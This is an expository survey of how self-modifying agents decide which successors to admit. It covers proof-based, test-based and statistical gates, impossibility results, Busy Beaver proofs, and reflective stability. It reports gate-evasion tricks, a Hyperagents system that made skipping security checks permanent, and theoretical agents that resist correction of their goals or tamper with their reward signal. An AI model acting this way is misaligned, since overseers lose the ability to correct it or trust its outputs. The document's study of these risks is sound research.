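Amin has published several versions of this system on GitHub under the username namin. In *lean-emerald*, a gate that accepts everything lets in both changes, after which (2 3 4) gives 48 and (+ 1 2) gives 6. The proof-based gate accepts only changes on a list, each of which comes with a Lean-checked proof. If the list is empty, it refuses the multiplication rule too. As with any test that requires a proof, a refusal does not show that the change is bad.

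The project also proves that any program that worked on the original tower and makes no changes to the tower itself gives the same result after any sequence of admitted changes, so no small losses add up over many handovers.

A gate can also recognize safe changes by their text. The strict gate in *lean-green*, by namin, accepts any rule of the form "if f is a number, do X, otherwise use the old rule", whatever X is. One Lean proof covers all rules of this form, at least for the first change to the original interpreter. A looser gate checks only that the rule starts by testing whether f is a number. If we replace "use the old rule" with "return 0", the strict gate rejects the rule but the looser gate still accepts it. The strict gate would also reject a harmless rule written in a different form.

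In this version, Claude can act as the proposer. The proofs cover the gate but not everything that happens before a proposal reaches it. Lean processes the model's text first, so a malicious command in that text would take effect before the gate ran. An attacker's proposal could also previously have switched the gate to a looser policy during its own evaluation, but the interpreter now prevents this by fixing the policy before evaluation starts.

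### Changing the gate

Programs in Amin's tower can also change the gates. Level 1 stores the policy for the gate between levels 0 and 1, and a program can replace that policy only if the change passes the gate between levels 1 and 2. There is always a higher level, so a change to a gate never has to pass that same gate.

*lean-grey*, by namin, shows what can go wrong. A program starts under a policy that rejects everything, so it cannot install a multiplication rule. It then replaces the policy with one that accepts everything and installs the rule. The multiplication rule is harmless, but the same steps would allow a rule that makes basic operations return 0.

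The project proves that this cannot happen under a certain condition. A policy is sound if it admits only changes that preserve old behaviour, whatever rule is currently in force. Replacement policies must come from a fixed table. If every policy in the tower and the table is sound, then no program can break old behaviour, however many levels up it makes changes. Every policy in the tower also remains sound after each change, which resembles hereditary endorsement. Someone outside the tower still has to check the table. The project leaves open whether a program inside the tower could verify the condition itself.

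*climber*, a related Lean project, applies the gate to changes in a system of logic. The proposer offers a new axiom scheme, along with a Lean proof that every instance of it is true. The starting logic, T₀, cannot prove Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The project shows this using three truth values, under which everything T₀ proves takes the highest value but Peirce's law can take the middle one. After the gate admits the law as an axiom, the extended logic can prove it and still proves only truths.

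The gate also accepts the scheme "if T₀ proves A, then A", and the extended logic then proves that T₀ is consistent. As in Fallenstein and Kumar's work, the assurance comes from a stronger system, here Lean. The demonstration is small, though, because T₀ has no rules for reasoning about provability. Its failure to prove its own consistency is therefore much easier to establish than Gödel's result about arithmetic.

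### Admitting agents by testing them

Nobody has a practical way to prove that a change to a coding agent's prompts or tools will make it better at programming. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead. Its agent is Python code around a fixed language model, and the candidates are the new versions the agent can produce by editing that code. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive. The parent analyzes records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.

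The acceptance rule is lenient. A new agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, which the system checks on 10 tasks. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, so the gains did not come only from fitting the test. But acceptance guarantees only that an agent passed a basic check of its ability to edit code.

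A stricter gate might have blocked this progress. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule requiring each child to beat its parent would have discarded them. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent together with its descendants. Hereditary endorsement also depends on descendants, but it requires all of them to be acceptable, whereas this search is meant to find lines that lead to better agents.

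Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, combined tests with proof checking. Their agent writes mathematical proofs and can rewrite its own workflow, prompts and tools, but not the software that scores it. A new version qualifies for scoring if its code runs and returns output in the expected format. Lean then checks every proof the agent produces. The scoring software ignores the agent's reports of success, rejects proofs with missing steps, and blocks commands that could substitute a different theorem for the assigned one.

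Over 15 generations, the share of 244 held-out problems that the best agent solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. The system replaced mastered practice problems with new and often harder ones. With a fixed set, the best agent reached only 32.0%. Each result comes from a single run. The proof checker guarantees only the theorems, so a bad successor may waste time but cannot get credit for a false proof. This suits work in which a checker can verify every output before anyone relies on it.

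Most agents' work is harder to check, and flaws in the tests can pass to the agents' successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which the agent can also edit its procedure for improving itself. Researchers added benchmark tasks that used untrusted security certificates, and the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark.

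### An error budget for a lifetime of changes

A test score is also partly luck, so repeated testing carries the cumulative risk that led Yudkowsky to prefer proofs. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that limits the chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful change. The gate can examine any candidate that can be compared with the current version on a fixed score, such as a trained model, a training procedure or a piece of code.

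The designer chooses a total error budget, δ, and the gate gives attempt number k an allowance of

```
α_k = δ / (k · (k + 1))
```

These allowances never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. A failed attempt still uses up its allowance. If each test keeps its chance of a wrong acceptance within its allowance, the chance that the gate ever accepts a change that is not an improvement is at most δ.

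One such test resembles a series of bets. The gate starts with 1 unit of play money and repeatedly stakes half its money on the candidate beating the current version on a new task. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, a loss multiplies it by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better on average, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the gate accepts the candidate when the money reaches that amount. The first attempt needs 40 units, which takes 10 straight wins, and the tenth needs 2,200 units, which takes 19. Wu and colleagues average over several stake sizes in one of their experiments.

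They tested the gate on a program that computes integrals and can change how finely it divides them, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. The next table gives the results at the looser of two accuracy requirements:

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with a bad change | Final tasks solved | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on 8 sampled tasks | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Further test with a 5% allowance each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
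| Further test with a shared error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The further test clearly helped, but sharing an error budget between attempts brought no further benefit here. At the stricter accuracy requirement, the eight-task rule also made no mistakes, and it reached the same final score as the others with far fewer comparisons.

In four artificial settings, the shared budget cut the proportion of runs with a mistaken acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference, and final performance was lower in all four settings because the gate also rejected more good changes. A candidate that wins 55% of comparisons had a 28.7% chance of passing the further test with a fixed 5% allowance, but only a 4.6% chance on the tenth attempt with a shared budget. No test with the same allowance as that tenth attempt and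 at most 512 comparisons could raise the chance above 14.6%. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of such gates, the number of acceptances is finite even if proposals continue forever.

The gate was also used while training an image classifier. It accepted the first proposed update, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%. It rejected the second, which had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development but won 401 comparisons and lost 405 in the gate's test. This shows the gate can work in a real training run, but two decisions are too few to measure its error rate.

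The guarantee holds only if the score and the distribution of tasks stay the same. It also requires a protected verifier, meaning no candidate can alter the gate, its data or its record of the budget. Even then, an accepted successor may be better on average but much worse in rare cases.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies a gate with a fixed error budget to coding agents. Only a small adapter and the software around a fixed language model can change. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the number solved rose from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These gains came from additions such as repeated attempts and self-repair, so they are not evidence that the gate itself improves performance.

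### Preserving old behaviour or earning enough value

Conservative extension and the value test can disagree in both directions. Suppose the battery robot's current program works at b = 1 and b = 2 but has no instruction for b = 0. A conservative extension must keep the two existing instructions and may do anything at b = 0. With the usual tolerance of 0.55, four of the eight possible successors illustrate the difference:

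| Successor | Preserves old behaviour | Every-state value test |
|---|---|---|
| CWW | accept | accept |
| WWW | accept | reject |
| CCW | reject | accept |
| WCW | reject | reject |

WWW breaks the robot, but the preservation test accepts it because the old program had no behaviour at b = 0 to preserve. The test rejects CCW for changing an existing instruction, even though CCW achieves nearly the optimal value.

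The test is even stricter if the old program already covers every situation. If the robot currently runs CCW, the gate would reject every other behaviour, including CWW, which earns more at every battery level. In general, the gate would accept a faster or shorter version of a complete program but reject any correction to a wrong answer, as well as any new strategy that does better overall but handles a few situations differently. This makes conservative extension a good test for adding features to an interpreter whose existing results are correct, but a poor one for improving an agent's decisions.

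Still, a gate that checks for preservation needs no reward function or model of the world, and repeated changes cannot gradually erode what already works. Some newer gates are designed to provide part of this protection by requiring improvement on some tasks and limiting the damage on others.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, tested such a rule on a language model that rewrites its own instructions. Each round had eight candidates, 1,500 mathematics problems and 1,500 general-knowledge questions. To qualify, a candidate had to solve at least 30 more mathematics problems than the current version and answer at most 30 fewer general-knowledge questions correctly. Their gate, BranchCert, reads the scores in random order and stops when it has enough evidence to accept a candidate or to conclude that none qualifies. Both conclusions have a limited chance of error,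 so BranchCert can certify a rejection, unlike a gate that waits for a proof.

BranchCert made no mistakes in 384 replays of recorded rounds and needed 19.4% of the scores on average. A gate that compared the programs on three mathematics problems and a small control set accepted an unqualified candidate in 57.8% of replays. When each gate ran its own improvement loop, the three-problem gate accepted 22 changes over three runs, 18 of them unqualified, and the final programs were slightly worse at mathematics than the originals. BranchCert accepted three changes, all qualified, and mathematics accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points.

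The limit on damage applies to the total, however. A candidate could fail 200 general questions that the old version answered correctly and still qualify if it answered 170 others that the old version got wrong. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse a rule that counts such changes separately. They consider agents that can change everything except the underlying language model. Let Z be the share of tasks on which the current agent fails, and L the amount that the candidate's results on those tasks add to the overall average reward. Let D be the average size of the change in reward on the remaining tasks, whether up or down. Then

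```
overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) · D
```

The rule sets a maximum for D and accepts a candidate only if L exceeds the worst loss that this maximum allows, by a margin that covers errors in the estimates. For example, suppose an agent fails on 40% of tasks and a candidate earns 0.25 more on them, so L is 0.1. If the maximum for D is 0.1, the worst possible loss is 0.06, so the overall gain is at least 0.04.

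This rule also excludes some good successors. If the same candidate changed its reward on the remaining tasks by 0.2 on average, it would exceed the maximum even if every change was an improvement and its true gain was 0.22. Raising the maximum to 0.2 would not help, because L would then have to exceed 0.12.

The rule also rejects every successor once an agent is good enough. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the maximum for D is 0.05. An agent that fails on 4% of tasks can gain at most 0.04, but the rule requires L to be more than 0.048, so it would refuse even a perfect successor. Cai and colleagues therefore propose another rule that measures each candidate's actual losses on the tasks the old agent could already do, and so can approve improvements beyond this point.

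## How far the search can go

A search for successors can stall because the space contains too many programs, because each verdict takes too long, or because no procedure gets every verdict right. A faster computer helps with the first two problems up to a point, but not with the third.

### How fast programs multiply

In the battery robot's grammar, a program is either an action or a test with two branches, each of which is a smaller program. A program with k tests therefore has k + 1 actions, and its size is 2k + 1. The number of ways to nest k tests is the k-th Catalan number:

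```
C_k = (2k)! / (k! · (k + 1)!)
```

This gives 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 for k = 0 to 4. Each test can be b<1 or b<2, which gives 2^k choices, and each action can be W or C, which gives 2^(k+1). The total is

```
programs with k tests = C_k · 2^k · 2^(k+1)
```

For k = 0 to 3, this adds up to the 714 programs of up to size 7. The next table shows how long a planner that reaches a million verdicts per second would take to test larger ones:

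| Tests | Size | Programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 640 | 0.6 milliseconds |
| 5 | 11 | 86,016 | 0.09 seconds |
| 10 | 21 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | 9.8 hours |
| 15 | 31 | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 660 years |

For large programs, each extra test multiplies the number of programs by nearly 16, so a computer 1,000 times faster would extend the search by only two or three tests.

Discarding duplicates reduces all of these programs to eight behaviours, but only because the robot's world is so small. Suppose the battery has 101 levels, from 0 to 100, and the grammar has a test for every threshold from b<1 to b<100. The 80 million programs with three tests have about 333,500 different behaviours, which is still manageable. With no limit on the number of tests, there are 2¹⁰¹ distinct behaviours, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

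Hereditary endorsement requires even more verdicts. If the 3.5 × 10¹⁰ programs with ten tests could choose successors from among themselves, it would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ verdicts to find out which successors each program would accept.

### What one verdict takes

In a small world where the successor can see the exact state, the planner can solve its value equations quickly. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether any policy reaches a given value in such a world takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

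The planner can also find the optimal values by linear programming, which minimizes or maximizes a sum subject to linear inequalities. In November 2026 OpenAI found a strongly polynomial method for linear programming. Huiberts counts this as one of the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of arithmetic operations such a method needs depends on the number of unknowns and inequalities, but not on how many digits the numbers have. This is useful when the discount factor is close to 1, where the older guarantees for policy iteration become weak.

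Describing a world by its features does not reduce the number of states. A world with 30 features that can each be on or off has more than a billion states. Michael Littman showed in 1997 that planning in worlds described by their features takes exponential time in the worst case.

A successor that faces an opponent needs a planner that can solve games. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) contains quasipolynomial algorithms for several kinds of games, including stochastic games, in which chance also affects the outcome. A quasipolynomial running time, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2^n.

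Under partial observation, a candidate's value is still easy to calculate if the candidate has a fixed amount of memory. Evaluating a controller with five memory settings in a world of 1,000 states means solving 5,000 linear equations. The other half of the value test, the optimum, is much harder to calculate because the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even for a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With no limit on the number of steps, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy exceeds a given value, even if later reward counts for less.

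Discounting still lets the planner approximate the value closely. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the value. By solving the 66-step problem, a planner with a tolerance of 0.55 can correctly accept every candidate that falls less than 0.54 short and reject every one that falls more than 0.56 short. More steps bring these two figures closer together, but a candidate exactly 0.55 short could remain undecided forever. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of steps. If each step has two possible observations, there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ sequences of 66 observations.

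### A candidate that defeats its gate

The robot's programs have no loops and cannot run other programs, so the planner can always work out what they do. It cannot always do this for programs in a general-purpose language. Rice's theorem (1953) covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

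Moser and colleagues, in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this idea to gates on self-modification. They give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise a score of 0. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q has a higher score. A gate examines p and q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects the change. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. No gate can be both:

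1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the change from p to q. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects. Kleene's theorem allows q to use its own text in this way.
3. The gate always halts, so q also halts.
4. If the gate accepts q, then q has a score of 0. The gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
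5. If the gate rejects q, then q has a score of 1. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

The same proof works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as programs can achieve two different scores. For example, if the robot's successors could run the planner, one of them could check whether the planner accepts it, then follow WWW if it is accepted and CWW if it is rejected.

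Rice's theorem already implies that a perfect gate is impossible. The proof adds an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. Moser and colleagues see this as the extreme form of a familiar problem, in which an agent learns to predict its evaluators and optimizes for their approval.

Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. A gate that accepts only changes with a proof of improvement is sound and more useful, but it misses infinitely many improvements. To prove that q improves on p, the proposer must show that p has a score of 0, which may require proving that p never halts. A computer could in principle list every provable improvement, but no computer can list every real one, so some improvements have no proof. This limit is separate from the Löbian obstacle because it affects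 even candidates that never reason about proofs.

### Searchers, coin flips and secret gates

A planner that needs only one good successor might not have to judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher that reads a proposer's code. The searcher must return a proposal that improves on p if there is one, and otherwise report that there is none. Rice's theorem does not cover this task, but a similar construction shows that no searcher can always succeed.

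The first proposal is a program q, and every later proposal is p itself. Program q runs the searcher on this proposer, and outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, then q is no better than p. If the searcher returns p or nothing, then q is an improvement and the searcher has missed it.

Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, halts however they land, and is wrong with probability at most 1/3. It then has only finitely many possible runs on any pair of programs, so a deterministic program could simulate them all, add up the probabilities of those that accept, and accept if the total is at least 1/2. That program would be a perfect deterministic gate, which is impossible.

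Keeping the gate secret prevents a proposer from writing q on purpose, but q still exists. The proposer can also learn about the gate from each acceptance or rejection. A gate that changes over time has a different troublesome candidate in each state. The theorems cover only fully automatic gates, so they do not settle what a gate could achieve by consulting a person.

### Limits set in advance

These proofs require q to have enough time to run the gate or the searcher. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees hold again if the searcher sets three limits in advance: the number of proposals it will consider, the time allowed to generate each one, and the time allowed to run each one. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within the time limit. The searcher tries every proposal and returns the first that beats p. By this measure, it returns only improvements and always finds one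 if there is one among the proposals that arrive on time.

A searcher that gives 100 candidates 1,000 steps each may need 100,000 steps in total. A candidate that runs the searcher inside itself will run out of time and score 0. The limits can differ between searches, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

The result extends to agents that act in an uncertain world, under stricter conditions. The agent must have finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and a time limit on each decision. Rewards and probabilities must be rational numbers, so that the gate can calculate the expected reward exactly by summing over every possible history. If the rewards or probabilities can be any real numbers that a program can compute to any desired precision, the gate can approximate the expected reward but may never establish that two scores are equal.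 It can still safely accept a candidate that is better by a definite margin.

### When the measured score rises and the true score falls

A searcher that is always right about a time-limited score can still make an agent worse. Moser and colleagues give an example with an even number of tasks. The first version of the agent solves all of them, but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes one slow answer fast and causes the agent to fail one task it used to solve slowly. With ten tasks, the results are:

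| Updates accepted | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update raises the measured score by 1, so the gate accepts it, but the true score falls by 1. After five updates, the agent can solve only half as many tasks as it could at the start.

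The decline occurs without deceptive candidates or measurement errors by the gate. A shared error budget would not prevent it, because every acceptance is correct by the measured score. Requiring each new version to keep the old one's successes would not prevent it either, because the gate already counts slow answers as failures. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost answers. It is an open question how fast the drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these checks.

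### Soundness, completeness and speed

A time-limited gate can be sound and complete for what it measures, but it may need a very long time. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no verifier for self-improving agents can be sound, complete and tractable (running in polynomial time) all at once.

A verifier can always reach an answer for a single finite environment by exhaustive checking, but if the language for stating safety requirements is expressive enough, some requirements are PSPACE-hard to check. No verifier can always determine correctly whether a requirement holds in every finite environment, however long it runs. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any Turing machine, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt. The sentence is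 true in some finite world if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could tell which sentences hold in every finite world could therefore decide which machines halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

The two papers agree that in a single finite environment, a verifier with enough time can get every answer right. Gumbau Mezquita adds that the time needed may be far more than anyone has. This part of the result assumes that some problems solvable with polynomial memory are not solvable in polynomial time. The paper also states that, under this assumption, some requirements take exponential time to check, but this does not follow, because the running time could be quasipolynomial. The result concerns the hardest requirements, so a planner with a simpler test, such as the value test in a small world, may avoid the problem.

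Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next self-modification will preserve a given safety property. The paper concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety. The theorem does not establish this, because a property can be undecidable for programs in general and still provable for one particular system. In Amin's tower of interpreters, for instance, programs can keep adding new rules, and a Lean proof still guarantees that old results survive every admitted change.

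### Classifying every five-state machine

The Busy Beaver problem shows how far exhaustive classification can go in practice. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine of a given size can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. Turing machines, the simple computers in Trakhtenbrot's proof, read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with five states and two symbols has ten instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each instruction either gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or tells the machine to halt. Each instruction has 21 possibilities, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, machines of this size.

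In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that this is the maximum, which meant showing that every machine that runs longer never halts. Their proof, written in the proof language Coq, works as follows:

1. The search starts with an empty table and fills in an instruction only when the machine needs it. It also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, about 92,000 times fewer than before.
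2. Each machine goes through a series of programs called deciders, which answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Most of them look for an invariant that contains no halting situation.
3. The deciders leave 13 machines, each of which needed its own proof.

Coq checks the enumeration and every verdict in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Filling in instructions only when the machine needs them would suit the start-state test but not the every-state test, as with the shortcut for decision trees.

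You can show that a machine halts by running it, but showing that a machine never halts can be much harder. Skelet #1, one of the 13, takes more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps to settle into a repeating pattern. A time limit can't replace a proof, because a researcher who assumed in 1988 that any machine still running after a million steps would run forever would have been wrong about the winner.

### Six states

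The same kind of enumeration gives about 33 billion six-state machines. As of October 30, 2026, 1,303 of them were still undecided, or 608 if machines known to be equivalent count as one, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. A machine found in June 2025 holds the record for the longest run. Numbers as large as its step count are physically impossible to write out in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025).

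For some of the undecided machines, deciding whether they halt is equivalent to solving a hard problem in number theory. One of them, Antihydra, corresponds to a sequence that starts at 8, where an even number x is followed by 3x/2 and an odd number x by (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the probability of this at about 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody has proved that it never happens.

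Even very short successors written in a general-purpose language could contain similar problems, so a planner for such a space needs a third verdict, "undecided". If the planner accepts one member of a pair and returns "undecided" for the other, it cannot yet determine whether they form a boundary pair.

Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value, though they present this as continuing a tradition. Allen Brady made the same prediction about the five-state value in 1990 and was wrong.

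### What cheaper proofs change

In 2026 AI made it much easier to produce proofs that a computer can check. The five-state proof drew on two years of work by an online community. In July, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate that proof into Lean for all but two machines, and the translation was finished 11 days later. In August a contributor called carrino used Claude to settle the last 290 undecided machines in a related four-state problem. BusyBeaverWiki's dated lists show that the number of undecided six-state machines, up to equivalence, fell from 999 at the end of August to 608 two months later. Increasing use of AI solvers was a large factor in September's progress.

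This makes a proof-based planner less conservative, because it can now get proofs for many good successors it would previously have rejected for lack of one.

Proofs that take less work are especially useful when simpler methods can handle most of the space. About one five-state machine in 14 million needed its own proof. At six states, figures from Blanchard and colleagues imply that about one in 10 million had needed its own proof or was still undecided. Automated provers can work through a few thousand hard cases, but the number of cases grows quickly with machine size. At seven states, about 12.8 million machines are still undecided.

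Some questions cannot be settled by any proof from a given set of axioms. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that halts if and only if the axioms of ZF set theory lead to a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever, so it cannot prove the Busy Beaver value for 748 states. In September 2026 a user of GPT-6 Astra reported a machine with only 256 states whose halting is independent of ZFC, a common extension of ZF. Stronger axioms can settle whether particular machines like these halt, but any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list will leave other cases undecided.

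A checked proof is also only as useful as its assumptions. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from feedback by changing their memory and stored instructions. It compares an agent with the best alternative procedure that stays within the same resource limits, and proves that the agent's average disadvantage shrinks to zero if several sources of error grow more slowly than the number of tasks. Lean confirms that this conclusion follows from the conditions, but it cannot check whether a real agent meets them.

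A proof also cannot correct a badly chosen score. Lean could verify all five updates in the ten-task example because each one raises the measured score.

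## What the accepted set shows about reflective stability

A finished search produces a list of the successors the planner accepts. To draw a conclusion about reflective stability, we also need to know which successors those programs would accept in turn. We can't learn this from the battery robot's programs, because none of them can choose a successor.

### From a list to a conclusion

Reflective consistency takes the least evidence to show. It is enough for the list to include one program of the planner's own kind, even if the search missed other programs the planner would accept. A list with no such program shows that the planner is inconsistent only if the search covered some programs of its kind. The robot's 714 programs include no planners, so they cannot settle the question.

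Stability takes a longer argument:

```
1. The planner has trait T.
2. The list contains every successor the planner would accept.
3. Every program on the list has T.
4. Every successor those programs would accept has T, and so on.
So every chain of successors that starts with this planner keeps T.
```

The third and fourth premises amount to hereditary endorsement, with T as the test of acceptable behaviour. The conclusion covers only chains that start with this planner, whereas reflective stability concerns every agent that has T. A single accepted set can therefore disprove reflective stability but not prove it.

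Suppose the planner is a satisficer that accepts any successor worth at least 5 from a full battery. It accepts CWW, which earns the optimal 5.737, and also CCW and WCW, which earn 5.263 each. It therefore treats optimal and non-optimal successors alike, as long as they earn at least 5.

To test the fourth premise, let each successor consist of a behaviour and a threshold. It follows the behaviour while in control, and accepts any successor whose behaviour earns at least the threshold. With eight behaviours and three possible thresholds (0, 5 and the optimal value), there are 24 agents. The satisficer, which follows CCW and has a threshold of 5, accepts nine of them:

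| Successor's threshold | Behaviours the satisficer accepts | Agents such a successor would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CWW, CCW, WCW | all 24 |
| 5 | CWW, CCW, WCW | the same nine |
| Optimal value | CWW, CCW, WCW | the three that follow CWW |

As before, the satisficer is reflectively consistent, because the nine agents it accepts include a copy of itself, but satisficing is not stable, because the nine also include agents that insist on the optimal value. Earning at least 5 is not stable either. All nine agents do so, but three of them have a threshold of 0 and would hand control to WWW, which breaks the robot.

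Pruning does even worse and leaves no hereditarily endorsed agents. The planner first removes the 15 agents that earn less than 5, then the three agents with a threshold of 0 that remain. None of the agents still left checks its successor's threshold, so each would accept an agent that follows CWW with a threshold of 0, and the next pass removes them all.

Suppose that every agent also requires its successor's threshold to be at least as high as its own. The satisficer then accepts six agents, all six survive the pruning, and every chain that starts with the satisficer keeps earning at least 5. Satisficing is still unstable, because three of the six require the optimal value.

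### Whose utility judges the future

The satisficer scores its successors by its own reward. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that differ in which utility function judges the future and which policy they expect to act in it:

```
Hedonistic:  E[ next utility    + γ · V(current policy) ]
Ignorant:    E[ current utility + γ · V(current policy) ]
Realistic:   E[ current utility + γ · V(next policy) ]
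```

E is the average over what the agent might observe next. A hedonistic agent judges each moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent judges by its current utility function but overlooks that a modification will change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what its successor will do.

Suppose each agent currently follows CWW and may switch to WWW before the first step. It can keep its utility function or replace it with one that always gives 1. The three agents then score their options as follows:

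| Agent | Keep CWW | Switch to WWW, same utility | Switch to WWW, utility always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5.737 | 5.737 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5.737 | 5.737 | 5.737 |
| Realistic | 5.737 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a constant utility of 1 is optimal after any history. Once it has switched, the agent may do anything, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score. An ignorant agent is indifferent between self-modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. Of the three, only the realistic agent keeps its original goal.

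A search for boundary pairs would find nothing for the ignorant agent, which accepts every successor. The hedonistic agent does have a boundary. With a tolerance of zero, it accepts the successors whose utility is always 1 and no others, and those successors would apply the same test to their own successors. Constant utility is therefore a perfectly stable trait, though no designer would want it.

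Even a realistic agent will preserve any mistakes its designers make in its utility function and resist their attempts to correct them. If it is supposed to learn its utility function over time, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. It may keep its utility function but tamper with the information that function receives, for example by changing the chess program so that it always reports a win.

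An accepted set of behaviours also gives limited evidence about goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that, without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives maximum utility whenever the latest action follows the policy. A planner that judges behaviour may therefore accept a successor with a different goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows this in a simulation of an agent running a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button to stop petrol production. At one step, it can change the reward it will get for electric cars before the button press. It is indifferent between values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which leave petrol cars more rewarding, but refuses 2, 2.5 and 3. At 2, its successor might build electric cars instead, which the original reward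 function values less. The agent therefore accepts a changed reward function in this test unless the change could affect what its successor builds.

### Trusting choices that are still to come

The realistic agent can foresee what its successor will do. Demski and colleagues tried to do without this foresight. They say that one agent trusts another, relative to a particular set of possible modifications, if it would not prefer to make any of those modifications to the other given the chance. An agent's properties tile if its earlier selves trust its later selves in this sense.

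The agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. In the standard example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that considers only its current situation refuses to pay once it sees heads, so before the flip it would prefer a successor that pays. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no such reason to change.

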